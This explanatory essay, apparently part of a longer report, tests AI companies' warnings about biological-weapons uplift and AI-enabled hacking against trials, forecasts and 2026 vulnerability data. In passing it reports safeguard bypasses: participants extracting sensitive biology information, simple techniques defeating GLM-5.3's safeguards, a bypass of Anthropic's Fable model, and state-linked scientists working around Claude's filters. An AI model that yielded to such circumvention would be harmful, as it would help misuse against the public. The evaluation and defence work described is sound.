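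Whether an AI company's warning gets that extra weight depends on which of the company's interests the listener has in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, treated Coxon's posts as a confession, saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity. The sceptics whom the Associated Press describes heard the same warnings as advertising meant to make the products seem all-powerful.

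## Warnings about biological weapons, tested against laboratory trials

Outsiders can rarely check what an AI company claims about misuse, but researchers have tested one of these claims in a laboratory. Since 2023, executives, scientists and officials have warned that AI could help people without training make a dangerous germ. In July of that year, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might fill the gaps in knowledge that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. The evidence was thin at the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the studies in this field (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It lists a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave students relevant information, but nobody measured what the students could have found without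 a chatbot.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against helping anyone make biological weapons. It called this "a precautionary decision", saying its models were doing so well on its tests that it could no longer rule out the danger. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with a new ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

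### "Cannot rule out"

A company can honestly write that it cannot rule out a harm whether it puts the chance at one in a thousand or at 60%. No later event can contradict that statement, so it never becomes a false alarm, but listeners also can't use it to learn whether the company judges risks well.

To specialists, "We cannot rule it out" meant roughly that the old safety test had stopped working. Luca Righetti, one of the organisers of the main laboratory trial, explained in a post for METR that companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology exams. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. After that, companies could no longer use such exams to show that a model was safe, but nobody had shown that a model that passes them is dangerous. Newspaper readers were more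 likely to think that a company using the phrase considered the harm probable or was protecting itself legally.

Anthropic's evidence in 2025 was mixed. In one trial, people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it. A laboratory test found no evidence of a benefit, but it had only eight participants, too few to reliably detect a modest one. Switching on safeguards was still reasonable, because under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of a deliberate epidemic justifies a precaution with fairly small downsides. The main downside here is that filters also turn away biologists with innocent questions. Since the safeguards are justified even if the probability of an epidemic is small, their use doesn't give the public a reason to believe it is large.

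### Uplift as the test

Taken literally, the claim that AI could help an untrained person make a pathogen is almost certain to be true, because even explaining a technical term counts as help. Whether the warning overstates the risk depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people could do with the web alone. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group of similar people who have the web but no AI.

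Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead when success is rare. If AI raises the success rate from one in a thousand to four in a thousand, the uplift is fourfold, but only three more people per thousand succeed. If it raises the rate from 20% to 35%, the uplift is less than twofold, but 150 more people per thousand succeed. A warning that quotes only the ratio leaves out the success rates, which listeners need to judge the risk.

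### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the web, with AI tools blocked.

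In the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus, using a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

For the trial, Hong and colleagues removed the filters that normally stop the models from answering dangerous biology questions. The preparedness paradox therefore doesn't arise here, because the companies' precautions cannot explain a poor result.

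The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the web (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help along the way. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of AI users succeeded. In one of the core tasks, keeping human cells alive, 69% of AI users succeeded against 55% of the others, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

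The researchers also asked participants how helpful they thought AI was. Between the second week and the eighth, the people using it came to think it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Most of the public is in the same position as the group without AI, having heard about the models' abilities but never tried to use them in a laboratory.

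### A null result is not a zero

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial short of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI truly doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. "No significant difference" therefore has the same weakness as "cannot rule out". Both are compatible with a wide range of effects, and people read them as confirming what they already believed.

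The range is more useful. Its upper limit is about 2.6 times in both the simple comparison of finishers and the pooled estimate. Even at that limit, about 17% of novices would finish the core tasks instead of 6.6%, and these novices had a stocked laboratory that someone else had paid for. So a company writing about mid-2025 models could say more than "cannot rule out". It could write that AI probably gives novices a modest advantage in laboratory work, and that a tenfold advantage is very unlikely.

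### Why the computer-based study came out so differently

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Their 57 participants answered questions and solved problems about biology on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Experts also attempted four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

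Both studies used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. The tasks explain more of it. A model can answer a question on a screen by itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Much of the 4.16 figure therefore measures how good the models are at biology questions. In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the advice themselves and notice when it is wrong, and a mistake may not show up for days.

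The participants differed too. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' volunteers had no scientific background, but the other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and some had tested AI models. They may have been better at getting useful answers than the Boston undergraduates, who had four hours' instruction. Of those undergraduates, 40% never showed the AI a picture of their work.

A warning that AI will help people *make* a pathogen should be judged mainly on laboratory evidence, so Hong and colleagues' trial is the better test of it. The computer study supports a narrower claim, that AI has largely removed the need for expert knowledge in computer-based tasks. In the same study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, even though the usual safeguards were on.

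### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone had seen the trial's results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median forecast of the share of participants who would finish all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

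| Forecast by | Web only | With AI | With AI, as a multiple of web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *0.8* |

The typical forecaster overestimated the success rate by a factor of nearly two for the web group and more than five for the AI group. Luck could explain the error for the web group, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about one time in ten. It cannot explain the error for the AI group, where a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people less than one time in a million.

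Disputes about whether AI warnings exaggerate are usually hard to settle, so this is valuable evidence. One trial can't show whether any single forecaster is calibrated, but 77 informed people answered the same question, and most of them erred toward overstatement.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages and the virologists did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The order reverses for uplift, the amount that AI adds. The virologists expected the least uplift, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, although dividing one median by another is crude and there were only 17 virologists. Someone who wants to know how worried to be about AI in particular might reasonably have listened to the virologists, despite their errors on the percentages.

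The forecasters' overestimate may also have little to do with alarm about AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of many kinds of treatments in social science studies, and the team also overestimated the effect when choosing its sample size.

### How much the result should reassure anyone

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

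Novices with chatbots are only one possible cause of an outbreak, which may explain why the change was so small after such a large surprise. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%.

Under the cost-loss rule, the correction makes little practical difference. Counting only the $1 trillion, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $300 million a year if the risk were 0.3% and $200 million if it were 0.2%. Both sums are far larger than the $1.9 million that Righetti says the trial cost. The forecasters' disagreement matters more than their correction, since a quarter of them had first put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

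Four new frontier models also came out while the trial was running, according to Righetti. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND. They looked at one core task in which people had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work.

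By the original count, 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. That is probably too high for novices in general, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest. Still, bad advice from the AI caused some of the apparent clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

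Warnings could also understate the risk. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Half the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for models nobody had tested. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on novices' inexperience in the laboratory. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without AI completed the cell task, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard.

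The trial also only partly tests Amodei's 2023 forecast. His estimate of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026, and the trial took place at the start of that period. Its results count against the idea that AI had by then supplied novices with the missing pieces, but they don't show what models could do by the end of the period.

The comparison group is also changing. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices plan an attack on paper better than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, a new model adds little risk even if AI as a whole adds a lot. Reflection notes that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

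### Trained people

Critics of the novice trials think they test the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Righetti accepts that his trial covered only one kind of threat, and says that trials with teams of experts are necessary but much harder to run. A test that Anthropic published in 2026 also suggests that trained people can gain from AI, though it again assessed written plans and not laboratory work. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, but the graders judged no plan fully workable.

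Actual use provides a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research by customers who had hidden their identity or location. All were working scientists, several with links to state programmes, unlike the untrained attacker described in the public warnings.

The safeguards worked unevenly. Anthropic's filter blocked one group's request for help with a grant application, and the company banned the accounts. But the operator of the service the group used was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the group's research papers. In a second case, a scientist turned to older, weaker models, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help. In a third, a scientist had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter let most of the work through by design in the last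 two cases, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were specialists working on new compounds that might also become medicines.

Anthropic wrote that it did not assert that the scientists intended harm. It wrote that the cases showed state-linked researchers getting around its controls, and did not mean that a biological threat made worse by Claude was close at hand. A search of 30 days' activity linked to hostile states' institutions had found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

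Press coverage dropped most of this caution. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* told readers that scientists had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", a claim the company had expressly declined to make. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, was more careful about intent, but "blocked" understates how much got through, since the company didn't succeed in every case. The article also quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may have known more than Anthropic published, but his description overstates what the published evidence shows the scientists were doing.

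## The 2026 warnings about AI hacking and what followed

No laboratory trial can test a warning about AI hacking, because the outcome depends on what thousands of attackers and defenders do. The nearest substitute is to follow one warning and see what happens next. A good candidate is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company chose not to release it to the public. Researchers have been counting software flaws and attacks ever since, and at least one early critic of the warning has partly revised his judgment.

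### Three decades of predicted catastrophe

Anthropic's audience had heard similar warnings before. In 1991 the writer Winn Schwartau warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and officials, think tanks and film-makers spent the next three decades imagining one. Lawson lists war games and docudramas such as Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. In 1996 RAND published a study based on a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks against its neighbours and the United States. By the autumn of 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

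Lawson thinks these scenarios sent policy in the wrong direction. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks blamed a failure of imagination, and people who want the government to prepare for an AI catastrophe now repeat the phrase. Lawson replies that officials in the 1990s had imagined too many new threats to know which to focus on. In the summer of 1999, as a student intern, he wrote reports for a database of chemical and biological terrorism, many of them about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to use anthrax. Officials kept worrying about germ weapons and cyberterrorism, but the hijackers of 2001 used neither.

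The thirty years without a cyber catastrophe still included serious disruptions. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer disrupted the internet so badly that an investment bank cut itself off for a week, as Healey (2026), who was on the bank's security team, recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. He thinks AI may bring back outbreaks of that kind in the near term. People watching only for an attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor could easily dismiss them.

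The failure of the old forecasts is also an imperfect guide to Anthropic's, because the company argued that AI had made it much cheaper and easier to find and use serious flaws, which had previously taken skills that few people had. If that was true, the years when attackers had no such help are a poor basis for predicting the years to come. People who had heard the earlier forecasts could still reasonably ask to see the evidence.

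### April: Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to steal data, take control or stop the program working. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers didn't know about, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

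Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. It also wrote that there was "reason for optimism", because the same abilities help defenders, and that the work of defence might take years. Its researchers expected defenders to come out ahead in the long run, after a difficult transition.

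*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several warnings that were stronger than Anthropic's. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said three days after the announcement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "It would be chaos." Both were imagining attackers having Mythos in April, before anyone had repaired anything, whereas Anthropic had described the abilities spreading gradually while defenders used a head start. A listener who heard only "disaster" would not have known that the company was trying to prevent that situation.

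Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, counts Anthropic's own "could be severe" among the exaggerations. That seems harsh based on the wording alone. His better point is that people respond to what they hear, whatever the exact words. The public probably learned more from the decision to withhold a model than from any sentence in the announcement, and the decision reminded some readers of GPT-2.

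Claims about the number of flaws also changed as others repeated them. Anthropic had written that the thousands of flaws it reported included "some in every major operating system and web browser". *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, described thousands of flaws "across every major operating system and browser". A reader pointed out that most of the thousands might be in obscure programs. Schneier and Lie were not hostile to Anthropic, and thought that holding the model back showed the company was serious.

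Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic hadn't said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist, and a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort them. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. That finding lowers the estimate of what Mythos added, but it also means attackers already had some of the ability.

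Other sceptics thought the warnings focused on the wrong danger. Jiwon Lim called fears of autonomous attacks "understandable, but misplaced" in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She argued that AI was mainly making old methods faster and cheaper. Microsoft had found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on a scam email if AI had written it. One person had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, but had directed every stage. Lim accepted that Mythos might be the next step, and most of her evidence came from before it existed.

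Banks and the governor of the Bank of England took the warning seriously. A reader who commented on Schneier's blog on 17 April was perhaps the least convinced. He said he saw no flood of critical flaws being fixed, and so no evidence for the company's claims. Whether such fixes appeared was a fair test of those claims, and it produced a result about three months later.

### June: governments respond

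By the start of June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in the two most serious categories, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The US government treated the model itself as the danger. On 12 June Amazon told the White House that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Fable, a related Anthropic model. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models because it found the rule so complicated to follow. It also raises the possibility that officials had political motives. By October Anthropic was offering newer versions of Mythos to security professionals who passed its checks.

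Ten days after the White House acted, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) said in their statement that the timeline was months, not years. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies meant the best models' hacking skill would be broadly available within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict it. On that reading, they were repeating the first part of Anthropic's warning and adding a deadline. They cited no secret intelligence for this prediction.

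If the agencies were right, controls on one company's model could delay the danger only briefly. Uren (2026) made this argument the same week in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A warning about Mythos alone would then misplace what AI adds, which affects how people respond. Those who think the danger lies in Mythos will try to restrict it, while those who expect every leading model to have the same skill soon will put their effort into fixing vulnerabilities.

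### July: VulnCheck's count

The surge in fixes had arrived by July. The US government's vulnerability database listed 45,207 new flaws between January and 27 July, nearly as many as in all of 2025, itself a record year, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, against 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI with the increase.

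AI was one of several causes of the increase in new entries. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites an international association of security teams that also blamed a jump in reports from the programming site GitHub and the numbering of a backlog of older flaws that had never been catalogued.

Anthropic's fear, however, was about attacks. The company VulnCheck tracks which flaws attackers have used. In late July, its researcher Patrick Garrity published the first proper count of AI-found flaws among them, in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list that Berkeley researchers keep of flaws found with AI's help, and checked the result against VulnCheck's records of attacks.

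| Group of flaws | Published | Used in attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, first half of 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| Flaws found with AI's help | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Flaws from Anthropic's project | 126 | 1 | 0.8% |

The total of 35,000 is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings in all, and only about one in 180 had become a published entry. The company's public ledger opened in May with 1,611 entries and never grew, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy.

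Garrity concluded that AI's role in finding flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", and that the effect so far was "real but modest". VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when customers believe most other flaws can wait. But Garrity had kept a public list of Anthropic's disclosures since April, so anyone could check that part of the work.

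### What an equal rate shows

Attackers were about as likely to use a published flaw whether or not AI had helped to find it (1.3% and 1.4%). This comparison is useful because AI might have found flaws that were unusually easy to attack.

The number of flaws used in attacks can rise even if the rate stays the same. If 1.4% of 40,000 published flaws are used in attacks, that is 560 flaws. If AI helps researchers publish 80,000 and the rate stays the same, it is 1,120, and defenders have twice as many to deal with even though no single flaw has become more dangerous.

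That doubling had not happened. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, while the number that attackers used for the first time rose by only 10%, from about 450 to 495. If attackers had used the same share of published flaws as before, the number would have reached about 650. This comparison is better evidence about Anthropic's warning than the 14 flaws are, and it supports the sceptics.

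This evidence may weaken with time. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before VulnCheck saw evidence of an attack, which suggests that many attacks on flaws made public in 2026 are still to come. The strongest flaw-finding tools were also available for only part of the period. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's project began in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI introduced theirs in May.

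The two rates are not quite comparable either, because the flaws found with AI's help are mostly recent, while the overall rate includes 148 old ones. Leaving those out cuts the overall rate from 1.4% to about 1%, so attackers may have used the AI-found flaws slightly more often than other new flaws. But 14 cases are too few to tell, since chance alone makes the 1.3% figure compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The single attack using a flaw from Anthropic's project is even weaker evidence, since any 126 flaws would lead to about two attacks at the usual rate.

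The most serious gap in the count is that it depends on people disclosing that they used AI. Researchers who use AI to find a flaw often say so when they report it, but criminals don't. A criminal who asks a model to write an attack on an ordinary flaw adds one to the first row of the table and nothing to the second. The figures therefore cover what attackers did with defenders' discoveries, while the April warning was about what attackers would discover and do themselves.

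Other measures come closer to answering that question, but their results conflict. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, as one would expect if AI were helping attackers work faster. But attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost exactly as many as in 2024 and 2025. The share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication, when defenders have had no warning, fell from 29% to 23%.

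### August to early October: a model anyone can download

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so Z.ai cannot withdraw it after release. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and warned that it was so capable that the company would hold back the files for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the files.

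On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that the models it had foreseen in April "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported a comparison in which GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had an interest in telling customers that a free competitor was unsafe. But on 17 September a US government centre had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking skill, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic alone for the main claim.

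The release of GLM-5.3 was close to a natural experiment for the April warning, because criminals could now get a model like Mythos. In the spring, Lambert had argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people were exaggerating the danger of open models, though he found the Mythos case more complicated than earlier ones. On 6 October, he wrote that people had presented Mythos as a weapon that would cause "mass societal destabilization" in the wrong hands, and that "it seems like this was wrong". More than a month after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's files, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, an existing rise in attacks would have sped up, but the world would still have been "more or less fine".

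Lambert deserves credit for treating the alarm as a prediction that events could contradict, which few people in this argument do, but his test was too short. The typical gap between a flaw's publication and the first known attack is 80 days, so five or six quiet weeks would be expected in most scenarios. Attacks are also hard to trace to a particular model. Anthropic can catch criminals who use Claude because it can read their conversations, but nobody can do that when criminals run a model on their own machines, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. The absence of any serious attack that investigators had publicly traced to GLM-5.3 was therefore much weaker evidence against the alarm than the absence of serious attacks in general.

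### October: PHP2Shell and GitLab

The apparent quiet ended less than three weeks later, when security researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Word of the flaws had leaked before repairs were ready, so PHP's maintainers had to schedule emergency fixes (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code, fixed a flaw that had the highest possible severity score and affected 12 years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Some people called the period Black October. In *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), the programmer Drew Silcock counted eight separate problems within about a week and wrote that they affected thousands of major sites and were "sending people into a panic".

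Anthropic had forecast a flood of software flaws, but a flaw's severity doesn't show who found it, and a flaw can sit in a program for 12 years and then be found without AI. It was just as easy to read too much into reports of attacks.

The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that intruders had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency, and that their behaviour looked like the work of an AI agent. The company later said it could not confirm that they had got in through PHP2Shell, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). It did not withdraw the claim about an AI agent, but that claim was an inference from how the intruder's commands were laid out. The same article describes a campaign that another firm, CYFIRMA, linked with moderate confidence to North Korea. Its operators were probing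 216 systems around the world for the PHP2Shell flaws, which is a reason to fix them quickly but does not mean that 216 systems were breached.

The coverage of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, had a similar problem. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reported that hackers had exploited another top-severity GitLab flaw on the project's server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) called it an attempt, so a count of successful attacks for 2026 will depend on which report is used. Alpine's maintainers rebuilt the server and discovered that their earlier update had left the flaw open.

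On 30 October Lambert reviewed his position and still largely stood by it, but he was "nervous about it" and noted that he was not a cybersecurity expert. Another large cryptocurrency theft had taken place that week, at the exchange Binance, though he pointed out that the industry has a long history of such thefts. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He accepted that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how people maintain software, and that he should have given more credit to those who had warned of it in measured terms.

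Lambert's revision mostly changed his wording. He had always expected more incidents, and in October he still expected people to muddle through. But he had not defined "fine", just as Anthropic had not defined "severe", so he and his critics could agree on nearly every fact about October and still disagree about who had been right. He did draw one usable distinction, between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure "actually going down". By the end of October, technology companies were having to work much harder, and the disruption had mostly been limited to people who run large digital services.

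### November: outages with no known attacker

Two weeks later, between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorganChase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Because these failures followed Black October, many people wondered whether AI was involved. But the Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

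Months of warnings may have made AI the first explanation that came to mind for the outages. Deepfake warnings seem to have a similar effect, leading people to mistake genuine clips for fakes. Big organisations have outages every year, usually with ordinary causes, so a vivid recent warning is not enough evidence that four or five in a week were an attack.

There was an indirect link, however, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs. Acting on a warning had turned out to be more disruptive than it looked in April, when "update your software faster" seemed to have almost no downside. In the cost-loss model, this raises the threshold for treating every newly found flaw as an emergency, especially when attackers go on to use only about one in seventy,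 but it is not an argument against the repairs.

### How the April warning has held up

Anthropic was right that others would soon have similar models. It took less than five months, and the Five Eyes agencies, which expected it within the year, were also right. "It will not be long" is vague enough to cover two years, but most people who heard it in April would probably have taken it to mean something like what happened.

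The claim about consequences has held up less well and is harder to grade. Attackers used 10% more flaws in the first half of the year, a far smaller rise than that in flaws discovered. Nobody has published a comparable count for the second half, the only period in which criminals could download something like Mythos, so the best evidence on how much more often attackers succeed is still to come. The months since April have brought emergency repairs, tired security staff and some break-ins whose cause is in dispute, but by the end of November no attack with AI had shut down a country's banks, power or water. The warning that consequences "could be severe" is consistent with this record, but it would be consistent with almost any. "An actual disaster" does not describe what followed GLM-5.3's release, though Wiblin was talking about a leak in April, so those events don't directly test that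 warning.

The warning was best supported on AI's contribution to finding flaws. Microsoft's and Oracle's updates confirm that AI helps find them, and the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December are further evidence. There is little evidence about AI's contribution to attacks, partly because attackers conceal their methods, and most of it still fits Lim's view that AI mostly speeds up familiar crime.

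This evidence understates how justified the warning was if early repairs prevented attacks, as the preparedness paradox suggests they might have. Repairs to the flaws on Anthropic's ledger can't have prevented much by the summer. Garrity (2026), in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, found that software makers had released only 27 fixes for the 1,611 entries by 21 July. But the project's partners were also repairing flaws in their own products, which didn't have to be listed on the ledger, and the large updates from Microsoft and Oracle fixed thousands of flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could otherwise have looked for in September.

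One way to estimate the effect would be to compare the software that Anthropic's partners maintain with software that got no such help. According to VulnCheck, a third of the flaws that attackers first used in the first half of the year were in systems for running websites, many of them in small add-ons for WordPress, a higher share than in the past. Attackers may have been moving to software that nobody was repairing. Garrity attributes at least part of the increase to a few companies that began cataloguing WordPress flaws on a large scale in 2024.

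Early repairs also weaken Lambert's argument that a leak of Mythos in April would have done little harm, which he inferred from the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Criminals who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August faced software that developers had been repairing with Mythos's help for almost five months. Criminals with Mythos in April would have faced the same software without those repairs.

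## How to word a warning so that it is believed and used

Anthropic's April warning that the consequences "could be severe" is hard to evaluate, mainly because it included no probability or date. Intelligence analysts ran into this problem 75 years ago and now have rules for avoiding it. Psychologists have tested some of those rules on ordinary readers.

### Words that stand for numbers

In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had thought they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story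 in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* and argued for tying each phrase to a range of probabilities.

American analysts now follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has its own scale, which Verma, Howgego and Padma reproduce.

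| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: over 99% |
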